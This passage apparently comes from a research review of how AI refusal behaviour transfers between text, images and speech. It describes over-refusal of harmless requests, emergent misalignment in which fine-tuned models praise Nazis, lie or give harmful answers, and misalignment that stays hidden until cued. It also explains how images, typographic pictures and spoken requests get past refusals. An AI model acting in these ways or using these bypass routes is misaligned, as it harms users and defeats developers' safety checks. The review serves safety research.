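*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) tests vision-language models and the language models they were built from on the same text-only questions. The questions come from XSTest, which has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to shoot a photo. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered before and after vision training.

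| Language model → vision-language model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama 2 7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

The 17-point rise for the smaller LLaVA is about 4.5 times its standard error, but the model also answered many more harmless questions. Its odds of answering rather than refusing rose 3.4-fold on the harmful questions and 3.6-fold on the harmless ones. For the larger LLaVA, both rose 1.9-fold. Both models seem to have become more likely to answer in general, while remaining about as good at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

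Harmful material in the vision training data explains little of this. A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data as unsafe, and retraining the smaller model without them lowered its unsafe response rate from 26.5% to 22.5%. This difference of eight questions could be chance, and the new rate was still more than twice Vicuna's.

### A picture with nothing harmful in it

Adding an image can weaken refusals further. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that even a blank or irrelevant image can lead a model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse as text alone. Since a blank image contains nothing harmful for the model to miss, adding it must change how the backbone processes the words.

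HADES is a set of 750 harmful written prompts with matching images. Vicuna, which received only the text, gave unsafe answers to 26.1% of the prompts. A version of LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 68.3% when each prompt came with a related photograph from the web. LLaVA's backbone had also been retrained, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs. Testing LLaVA on the same prompts without photographs would show how much the retraining and the photographs each contribute.

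### Measuring the distance between images and text

One hypothesis is that image tokens reach the backbone as vectors unlike those of any words, so refusals learned from words apply to them poorly. Yang, Stice and colleagues tested this with the modality integration rate (MIR), a measure from earlier work. At each layer k, it compares the set of image-token vectors V_k with the set of text-token vectors T_k, after rescaling them and removing outliers:

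MIR = log Σ_k D(V_k, T_k)

D(V, T) = |μ_V − μ_T|² + Tr(C_V + C_T − 2(C_V C_T)^½)

μ is the average vector of a set, and C is its covariance matrix, which measures how much the entries spread and how they vary together. Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If each vector were a single number, D would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the image values had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the text values had an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, D would be 4 + 1 = 5. Because of the logarithm, an MIR higher by 1 means the total distance is about 2.7 times as large.

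Across five models, the unsafe response rate on HADES had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR measured after pretraining, when only the connector had been trained. Neither result is strong evidence, because with five models a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and the models also differ in their data and training. The two MIR measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, which supports the narrower claim that the gap arises early and persists.

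### What ReGap achieves

Reducing the gap directly is a better test of the hypothesis. ReGap, the method that Yang, Stice and colleagues propose, adds a penalty while the connector learns from captioned images:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) · Σ_a Σ_b |v_a − t_b|²

L_caption is the ordinary loss on the caption, v_a are the m image-token vectors entering the backbone, and t_b are the n text-token vectors. α is set so that the two terms start out about equal. The training uses no safety examples.

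The table gives unsafe response rates as percentages. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put some or all of the harmful meaning in the image, so their text-only scores are harder to compare with the rest.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, web photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| HADES, generated images | 26.1 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| HADES, altered images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
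| MM-SafetyBench, average of three versions | 2.6 | 32.7 | 30.7 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of all seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

The fall of 16.3 points with web photographs is far too large to be chance, so changing the connector's training can affect safety. But on average ReGap closed only about a seventh of the difference between LLaVA and Vicuna, and it made no difference on FigStep, which presents harmful requests as text in an image. Results were better for two other models. ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, though MiniGPT-4's figures cover only HADES. Applying the penalty during fine-tuning instead barely helped and sometimes left the model unable to produce useful answers.

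The penalty moves images closer to text, but it also pushes the tokens within a picture to resemble each other, which could blur detail. This happens because the average squared distance over all image-text token pairs equals the squared distance between the two averages, plus the spread of the image tokens, plus the spread of the text tokens. The text vectors are fixed at this stage, so the penalty can reduce only the first two terms. LLaVA's scores fell on eight of ten general tests, mostly by small amounts. The largest drop was from 58.2% to 55.6% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. Several kinds of training described earlier also weakened this ability.

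### When safety training in text was enough

Some researchers have found that text-only safety training protects a vision-language model well. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained the backbone of LLaVA-1.5 on harmful and harmless questions in text, with the loss

L = −0.5 · L_harmful + L_refusal + KL

L_harmful is the ordinary loss on a harmful answer. It has a minus sign, so training makes that answer less probable. L_refusal trains the model to give a standard refusal, and the KL term keeps its answers to harmless questions from changing much. The researchers call this unlearning, although L_refusal is refusal training.

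They compared it with training on images and text together, then tested every version on the same two sets of harmful requests with images. The table gives the rate at which a classifier labeled each version's responses unsafe.

| Safety training | Test set 1 (%) | Test set 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75.7 |
| Unlearning, text only | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Unlearning, narrow image set | 21.0 | 28.5 |
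| Fine-tuning, narrow image set | 38.2 | 61.1 |
| Fine-tuning, broad image set | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The narrow set contained only pictures of written requests, while the broad set drew on eight sources. Fine-tuning on the broad set worked almost as well as text-only unlearning, and fine-tuning on the narrow one hardly worked on the first test. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms covered matters more than the modality. The table is consistent with this, but no two versions covered the same harms in different modalities. Text-only training also took 2.2 hours instead of about 14.

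### Unlearning in both directions

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same loss on three models and tested transfer both ways. They trained one version of each model on text and tested it on FigStep's pictures. They trained another on harmful requests with images and tested it on 72 written prompts. They also tested the text-trained versions on a more varied set of pictures containing harmful writing. The rates again come from a classifier.

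| Model | Text training, FigStep (%) | Text training, varied pictures (%) | Image training, written prompts: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | under 0.5 | 16.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 |
| IDEFICS | under 0.5 | 39.4 | 31.9 → 9.7 |
| InstructBLIP | under 0.5 | 19.2 | 15.3 → 2.8 |

The tests differ in more than modality, which may partly explain why text training appears to transfer almost perfectly to pictures while image training appears to transfer less well to text. The written prompts include indirect, academic and fictional phrasings. There are only 72 of them, so LLaVA's 13.9% is ten answers and InstructBLIP's 2.8% is two. Results on the varied pictures also show that the near-zero rates on FigStep depended partly on its uniform style.

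The classifier undercounted unsafe answers. Three people labelled a sample, and the classifier missed 49% of the answers they judged unsafe. For models that had been through unlearning, it missed 74%. If it also missed three-quarters of the unsafe answers on FigStep, a reported rate of 0.5% would actually be about 2%. That is still low, but the rates on the varied pictures could be considerably higher than the table shows.

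Balaji and colleagues reduced the remaining rates by training only the parts of the backbone that most influence the other modality. The rate on written prompts fell to 1.4% for LLaVA and zero for the other two models, and the rate on the varied pictures fell to zero for all three. Choosing those parts requires a small sample of harmful requests in the other modality, and the researchers report the best setting for each model. Because the classifier missed so much, people need to check the zeros.

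### Visual self-fulfilling alignment and the case against transfer

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, that safety training in one modality does not transfer to another. Their method, VSFA, trains a model on 700 generated pictures of threatening scenes with 4,200 neutral questions and answers, such as a description of what the picture shows. The training data contain no refusals. Repeated exposure to threatening scenes is meant to make the model more cautious.

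One study compared three versions of each of four models, trained on images, on text-only safety data, or on a mixture of the two. On harmful requests with images, the image-trained version had the lowest rate of unsafe responses, 4 to 7 points below the mixed version. The researchers argue that text training changes the backbone but not the visual pathway.

But their image training also froze the vision encoder, so training only the language model can't explain the difference. One version also used neutral descriptions while another used explicit safety data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of modality from that of the training material. A fairer test would replace each picture with a written description and keep the same questions and answers.

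The order of training may explain much of the apparent conflict between the other studies. Vicuna was trained to refuse before it became part of LLaVA, and the later vision training made it refuse less often. Chakraborty and colleagues and Balaji and colleagues gave text-only safety training to models that could already process images, with no later training stage to undo it. Their training also penalised harmful answers directly, whatever the form of the request. No study here gives the same safety training to one copy of a model before vision training and to another copy after it, so this explanation remains untested.

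### Missing the danger, or seeing it and answering anyway

Sometimes the words of a request are harmless and only the image makes it dangerous. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss of safety "cross-modal safety drift" in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. In a pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and to 53.3% when it was in the image.

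A model may fail at such a request because it doesn't detect the danger in the picture, or because it detects the danger but doesn't respond with caution. Xiao and colleagues inspected 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the danger, as when it gave ordinary advice on communication without mentioning a gun in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element but raised no safety concern. In one case, it correctly identified an object as a firearm, then gave the requested advice about its parts.

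The first category is based on what the model didn't mention, but a model can detect something without mentioning it. The 37% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of failures to see. Improving the model's vision would not fix most of these cases.

The study also compared pairs of requests that had the same picture and intent but differed in whether they used openly harmful words. Inside the model, the two requests were close in meaning but far apart in their tendency to trigger a refusal, so refusal seems to depend heavily on the words themselves. Attention measurements provide weaker evidence for this. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text tokens, while harmful parts of pictures received 3.0% of the attention on image tokens. However, a picture usually has far more tokens than a short question, so each part would receive a smaller share anyway.

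Their remedy, SRT, is meant to make pictures trigger the caution that the model already shows with harmful text. It takes the average internal vector for harmful written requests, subtracts the average for picture-based requests that the model wrongly answered, and adds the difference at one layer whenever the model runs. The researchers adjust this vector so that it has little effect on harmless questions, and they do not change the model's weights.

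The SIUO benchmark pairs harmless text with harmless pictures that together create a risk. SRT cut Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe response rate on it from 46.7% to 19.8%. This suggests that the model retains the refusals it learned from text but that pictures often fail to trigger them. The results were weaker on HoliSafe, where harmless text with a harmful picture led to unsafe answers 92.5% of the time before SRT and 64.5% after it.

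### Speech

The same gap appears in speech. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) converted 1,400 harmful requests to speech using one synthetic voice and counted only the cases in which the model understood the request. Phi-4-multimodal refused 50.0% and gave unsafe answers to 9.9%, while Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% and gave unsafe answers to 11.4%. Most of the responses that weren't refusals were harmless, so judging the models by their low refusal rates alone would overstate the danger.

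On a relative measure, safety was 22% worse in speech than in text for Phi-4-multimodal and 31% worse for Qwen2-Audio. Phi-4-multimodal has a frozen language backbone, but that evidently was not enough to give speech the same protection as text.

Some evidence suggests that refusals of spoken requests come largely from the language model. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested five models that refused between 60% and 100% of spoken harmful requests, and excluded a sixth that refused almost none. In all five, refusal depended much more on the middle and later layers of the language model than on the tested parts where audio enters it. In one model, a pattern of activity found using text alone had nearly the same influence on refusals of speech. The recordings were word-for-word readings of written prompts, so the models may have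 refused by forming something like a transcript. Real speech also conveys tone and background sound, which a transcript would lose.

Average unsafe response rates can hide large differences between types of harm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe response rate for audio was 28.2 points below its average on physical harm and 17.2 points above it on psychological harm. If the mix of requests differs between modalities, the resulting difference in unsafe response rates could therefore be mistaken for an effect of modality.

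### Video, several images and long documents

These studies leave out several common kinds of input, and none compares refusals of the same harmful requests across text, video frames, multiple images and long documents. Refusal rates for single images are a poor substitute, because a loss on one kind of input often doesn't appear on another.

Each of these regimes may also have its own weakness. The SIUO results show that two harmless parts can form a harmful request, and a set of images has more parts to combine. A model that samples two video frames a second may miss a brief but important detail. In a long document, the harmful passage may be thousands of tokens from the question. Whether these differences weaken refusals is an open question.

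### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse too often. Yang, Yang and colleagues compared VSFA with VLGuard, a dataset that Zong and colleagues built for safety training on images. VLGuard's training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions with answers. Each harmless image comes with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so the model can't learn to refuse from the image alone.

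The table gives average unsafe response rates on three image-based tests, followed by refusals of ordinary questions from MM-Vet. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Unsafe: no safety training on images | Unsafe: VLGuard | Unsafe: VSFA | Harmless refused: VLGuard | Harmless refused: VSFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
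| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.5 | 19.3 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7 | 24.0 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 1.8 |

The two methods were almost equally safe on average, but models refused three to seven times as many harmless questions with VLGuard. With a third defence, which adds a warning to the prompt, models refused 25% to 31% of them. The comparison omits the original models' refusal rates, so it can't show how many refusals each method added. The harmless questions came from MM-Vet and were ordinary ones. A test closer to XSTest, with harmless requests that look dangerous, would probably reveal more over-refusal.

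Xiao and colleagues measured the share of SIUO answers that were both safe and helpful. SRT raised this share from 38.2% to 69.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so its safety gains did not come simply from making the model refuse everything. The model's MM-Vet score held steady, at 65.0 compared with 64.4, but this result is less informative because the researchers had used MM-Vet's questions as the harmless examples when adjusting SRT.

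Over-refusal in speech can come from ignoring background sound. *AOR-Bench* (2026) covers requests that seem harmful from the words alone but are harmless in that context. A model that judged only a transcript could refuse them even if its text safety training had carried over perfectly.

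## Fine-tuning that damages safety more visibly with images than with text

Fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training, and a text-only test may miss the damage. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a small vision-language model to give prejudiced answers about faces. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about photographs. In the version with the fewest trained weights, answers to text-only questions still looked almost normal.

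This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples in a narrow area produces bad behaviour well outside it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example, in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. A misaligned model can respond harmfully even to an innocent question, whereas weak refusals matter only when someone asks for something harmful.

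### The model and the tests

Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that had already been through safety training. Their dataset pairs about 1,800 photographs of faces with loaded questions and racially stereotyped answers written by other AI models. They trained on 1,500 of these examples, once each, using LoRA matrices in both the backbone and the vision encoder. They varied the rank of those matrices from 8 to 256, and the number of weights the training can adjust grows in proportion to the rank.

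They asked each version 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, three times each. The vision-language model GLM-4.6V scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100 (catastrophic). Cosmetic flaws score below 10, and complying with a request that the model should refuse scores at least 40. The researchers kept the worst of each question's three scores and averaged these across questions, so the result measures severity rather than the percentage of bad answers.

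### A model that would pass in text

| LoRA rank | Tested with images | Tested with text alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 ± 1.51 | 1.19 ± 0.52 | 37.9 |
| 128 | 70.71 ± 1.22 | 41.19 ± 2.51 | 29.5 |

The original model scored 1.37 ± 0.33 on the image questions. At rank 8, the fine-tuned model's text score was slightly lower than that, so a developer who tested only text would have seen nothing wrong. If the ± figures are standard errors, the text result is consistent with about five of the 150 questions scoring around 35 and the rest scoring zero. Those five would not be visible in the average, but someone reading the individual answers might have noticed them.

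The gap persisted at every rank but was smaller at rank 128 because the image score levelled off sooner than the text score. Doubling the rank to 256 raised the image score only to 71.38. Both differences in the table are more than ten times their standard error, so chance variation in the questions chosen for each set can't explain them.

The rank-8 image score needs checking. Gulati and Raval report the same figure, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different model, trained on data of which only 10% was harmful. Two models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both numbers, so one of the figures is probably a copying error. The gap at rank 128 doesn't depend on the rank-8 score.

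### What the remedies recovered

Gulati and Raval tried two remedies on the rank-128 model. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated area lowered its image score from 70.71 to 40.79, which removed 43% of the rise above the original model. Like SRT, the second remedy, steering, shifts the model's internal vectors h at one layer:

new h = h − α · c

Here c is the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' vectors, and α sets the strength. The best setting lowered the score to 50.36, removing 29% of the rise. These scores are for image questions, so they don't show whether the gap between images and text narrowed.

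Even the partial recovery may be less secure than it looks. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Gulati and Raval report no such control. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless training can hide misalignment. After 10,000 harmless examples, models previously trained on insecure code could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code.

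### Was it the images?

Every harmful training example included an image, so an image at test time may act as a cue for the trained behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of effect in text when they trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when they asked for the answer as a Python string. If images work the same way, the gap in Gemma reflects how closely the test resembled the training, and training on written stereotypes might produce a model that looks worse in text. The parallel is imperfect because Gemma's main training runs contained no harmless examples.

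*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. Changing the format of the training prompts but not their content greatly affected how much misalignment appeared.

The two sets of questions also differ in subject. A reasoning problem gives a model little occasion to stereotype, whereas a photograph of people is fairly close to the training data. The original model's low image score shows that the photographs don't provoke bad answers before fine-tuning, but the two sets may still differ in how sensitive they are to the damage fine-tuning causes.

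The judge may also have widened the gap, because it was instructed to look for answers that misrepresent the picture, an error that cannot occur in a text-only question. One fine-tuned model received a score of 95 for describing a skydiving scene unrelated to its picture, which may be a failure of vision as much as of values. In the steering results, increasing α from 1.1 to 1.7 at one layer raised the score from 55 to 69, which Gulati and Raval attribute to less coherent answers. If they are right, the score partly measures incoherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual tests of emergent misalignment can confuse it with lost capability. Single LoRA runs on Janus-Pro left its other abilities intact, but they did not modify a vision encoder.

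The study has some useful controls. It tests the original model on the image questions, and the gap remains at every rank when the score uses the average of the three answers instead of the worst one. With averaging, the image score at rank 128 is 55.23. The study lacks a version of the model trained on text, the same questions asked with and without pictures, and human ratings. It also lacks a version trained only on harmless answers about the same faces, although the dataset includes a safe answer to each prompt. That version would show how much of the change comes from the harmful content and how much from narrow training on faces.

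Another model might not show the same gap. In text tests, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports significantly less misalignment in Gemma models than in Qwen and Llama models given the same training. This may partly explain Gemma's low text score at rank 8. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment was far from universal among 12 open models, so some models might pass both tests.

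### Harmless training on visual tasks

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported this for text models trained on ordinary instructions, and LLaVA-1.5's vision training had a similar effect. Researchers need to test the same requests as text and as images, before and after training, to find out whether such training does more damage with images.

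*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models trained to reason at length, along with the models they were built from, and repeated some of the tests with each picture replaced by a written caption. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses before and after the reasoning training. JailBreaKV consists of requests designed to get around refusals.

| Original → reasoning model | MM-SafetyBench, images | MM-SafetyBench, captions | JailBreaKV, images | JailBreaKV, captions |
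|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → R1-Onevision | 66.5 → 79.6 | 48.2 → 65.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 6.8 → 23.2 |
| Kimi-VL → Kimi-VL-Thinking | 47.7 → 61.5 | 57.6 → 55.7 | 22.5 → 33.9 | 19.3 → 29.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision → LLaVA-CoT | 38.5 → 72.3 | 58.5 → 60.1 | 5.7 → 33.6 | 44.3 → 40.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B → MM-Eureka | 59.6 → 60.1 | 48.6 → 50.2 | 15.0 → 11.8 | 9.6 → 10.7 |

On average, the unsafe response rate rose by 15.3 points with images and 4.5 with captions on MM-SafetyBench, and by 13.9 and 6.0 on JailBreaKV. Much of the difference comes from the Llama pair. The original Llama model was already unsafe with captions, so its unsafe response rate with captions had less room to rise. Without that pair, the rises on MM-SafetyBench are 9.1 points with images and 5.5 with captions, and on JailBreaKV both are 9.3. R1-Onevision lost about as much safety with captions as with images. A caption can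 also omit a dangerous detail or make it more explicit than the image does, so the comparison is imperfect.

A safety gap between text and images is harder to interpret when it is measured only after training. *The Forgotten Shield* (Zhao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was less safe than the original. On a scale where 1 is safest, Lingshu scored 0.475 on general harmful requests in text and 0.238 when they appeared as writing in an image. On medical harmful requests, it scored 0.602 in text and 0.347 in images. But Lou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 67.2% of requests on FigStep, which uses the same kind of image, so much of Lingshu's gap may have existed before the medical training.

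Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, argue that harmless examples weaken refusals by biasing models towards compliance, because almost every answer in visual instruction data does what the user asked. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a mixture of ordinary examples and refusals of harmful requests, after replacing the pictures in the refusal examples with unrelated harmless ones. The share of MM-SafetyBench requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 96.4% to 0.2%, the same result as training with the original pictures. The content of the pictures therefore mattered little for this model, though another model still failed to refuse 38.4% of FigStep requests after the same change. The training also reduced the share of XSTest's harmless questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered, from 92.0% to 79.2%.

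### Harmless training on speech

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three audio models on harmless spoken questions. When the recordings were chosen at random, Audio Flamingo 3's unsafe response rate on 520 spoken requests rose from 7.7% to between 13.9% and 24.6%, depending on the amount of data. Qwen2.5-Omni's rose from 0.2% to between 5.2% and 12.3%. The highest rate for any model was 87.1%, after fine-tuning on a specially selected set of harmless recordings.

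For two of the models, the researchers also trained a version on written transcripts of the same recordings. All the harmful test requests were still spoken.

| Model | Before (%) | After training on speech (%) | After training on transcripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.4 |

Training on speech did more harm than training on text to one model, but less to the other. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the models' connectors, because Audio Flamingo 3's compresses speech into vectors unlike those of text, while Qwen2.5-Omni's passes the encoder's output on almost unchanged. Two models are too few to test that explanation, and their training settings also differed. Results may vary a good deal between runs, since the third model, Kimi-Audio, scored 5.4%, 2.9% and 32.7% after training on random samples of a quarter, a half and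 three-quarters of the data. The study includes no written harmful requests, so it can't show whether training on speech damaged the models' refusals of them.

The researchers looked for the cause in a pattern of internal activity that separates refused requests from answered ones. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the pattern's strength fell from about 186 to 34 after training on speech but stayed near its original level after training on transcripts. The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. The pattern's strength fell from about 310 to 37 after speech and to 42 after text, even though the text-trained version gave more unsafe answers. The researchers also had only one answered request from the original Qwen2.5-Omni to define the pattern from.

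The models could still refuse when told to. Roh and colleagues added a written instruction to decline harmful requests and retested one badly affected version of each model. The unsafe response rate on the 520 requests fell to 0.6% or less for all three models.

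## What developers publish about losses by input type

People who use a commercial model usually see only the finished version, so they depend on its developer to tell them what got worse. Google publishes a short document called a model card with each Gemini release. These cards are unusually useful for this purpose because they compare the new model's safety with a predecessor's and give separate figures for text requests and requests with images. But they describe the tests in too little detail for anyone to track a loss from one release to the next.

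### Gemini 2.5 Flash

*Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the model generated 4.1% more unsafe text and 9.6% more unsafe image captions than its predecessor. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) confirms both numbers for a preview version from April 2025, but the general release did worse. Both columns in the table give changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

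| Automated test | Preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, text requests | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Safety, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Safety, requests with images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The three safety rows measure how often answers violate Google's content policies, so a plus sign there means the model got worse. In the last two rows, a plus sign means it improved.

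The card reports the figures as absolute changes, meaning percentage points, whereas the OECD's wording suggests a relative increase. If 5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to text requests had violated policy, a 4.1-point rise would bring the rate to 9.1%, while a relative rise of 4.1% would bring it only to 5.2%. The image row covers any written answer to a request that includes an image, not just captions.

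The card gives only the changes in violation rates, not the rates. Since a rate can't be below zero, the general release must have violated policy in at least 12.9% of its answers on the image test. This figure doesn't describe everyday use, because safety tests normally concentrate on requests likely to cause trouble.

It is less clear that image safety suffered more than text safety. The two tests presumably use different requests, and one set may be more sensitive, as in Gulati and Raval's study. Between the preview and the general release, text safety worsened slightly more than image safety (by 4.6 points against 3.3), assuming Google ran the same tests on both versions.

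Between the preview and the general release, capability scores rose on two image tests, from 76.7% to 79.7% on MMMU and from 62.0% to 65.4% on Vibe-Eval. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a text test of short factual questions, fell from 29.7% to 26.9%. If the test had its usual 4,326 questions, that fall is almost three times the standard error of the difference. The score on the AIME mathematics test fell from 78% to 72%, or about two problems out of 30. The model therefore seems to have lost some factual recall in the update. The card lists these scores but doesn't include any discussion of the falls.

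### Google's explanation

Google DeepMind attributes the safety changes to its work on instruction following, which made the model more willing to answer requests that earlier models may have refused incorrectly. Staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and judged the losses to be overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The latter were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. Evaluators outside the development team also tested the model with prompts that the developers don't see, and found its content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

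The explanation is plausible, since LLaVA-1.5 also began to answer more questions, both harmful and harmless, after its vision training. But a general increase in willingness to answer doesn't explain why the preview's violation rate rose more than twice as much with images as with text.

The manual review is also hard to weigh without numbers. The old model's answers produce false positives too, and these cancel out in a comparison unless the new model produces more. It might do so if it answers more borderline requests, but readers would need the counts for both models to know. Reviewing flagged answers also can't reveal unsafe ones that the automated test missed. In the unlearning study by Balaji and colleagues, the classifier missed about half of the answers that people judged unsafe.

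### From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google DeepMind has kept the same three safety rows in its later cards, including *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). It has replaced the row for instruction following with one for unjustified refusals, which are refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely. A minus sign marks an improvement in every column of the table.

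| New model | Compared with | Text | Several languages | Images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −1.84 | −21.7 | −14.41 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
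| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

None of these models got worse with images. Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite reduced both violations and unjustified refusals, so a model can become more willing to answer without becoming less safe. This slightly weakens Google's explanation for 2.5 Flash, since greater willingness alone was evidently not enough to cause a loss.

The Flash-Lite result is the best argument for reporting each input type in a separate row. With text alone, the new model looks about one point safer than the old one. With images the difference is 21.7 points, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have violated policy in at least 21.7% of its answers on that test.

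The changes in Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably too small to mean anything. The test would need about 66,000 requests for a change of 0.33 points to be twice its standard error if both models violated policy 10% of the time, or about 7,300 if they did so 1% of the time. The commentator thezvi also calls the safety numbers a wash in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google DeepMind says the model outperforms Gemini 3 Pro on both safety and tone, although two of the three safety rows rose slightly.

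Google DeepMind's wording also varies. It listed a 5.45-point fall in violations across languages as one of the ways Gemini 3.6 Flash outperformed its predecessor. Two releases later, when the same measure rose by 5.4 points, the company wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". It did state the loss in prose, where a casual reader would notice it.

### Why the changes can't be added up

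Adding up a column may not reliably show how much the Flash models have changed overall. From Gemini 2.0 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the text changes sum to +1.1 points and the image changes to +10.6. Taken literally, the image total would mean that the newest of these models is far less safe with images than a model from early 2025.

Google warns in these cards that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because it keeps revising its automated tests and the requests in them. The total of 10.6 points is therefore not evidence of a lasting loss. But the cards don't show a recovery either, because none of them compares a later model with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Running the current image test on that older model would show whether the loss lasted.

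The four zeros in a row are also odd, unless these models almost never violate policy on the image test and so have no room to improve. But if the test stayed the same, Gemini 3 Flash would still have had a violation rate of at least 10.6%, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had at least 12.9% and the newer model improved by only 2.3 points. Either Google changed the test, or it compared Gemini 3 Flash with a later and safer version of 2.5 Flash, or a substantial violation rate stayed the same through four releases. These explanations call for quite different responses, and readers could tell them apart if Google published the violation rate itself.

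### Which inputs the capability tables cover

Capability scores are easier to follow because each new card also gives the previous model's score. The table gives accuracy in percent. CharXiv has questions about complex charts, MRCR tests whether a model can find the right passages in a very long text, and LVBench tests understanding of long videos.

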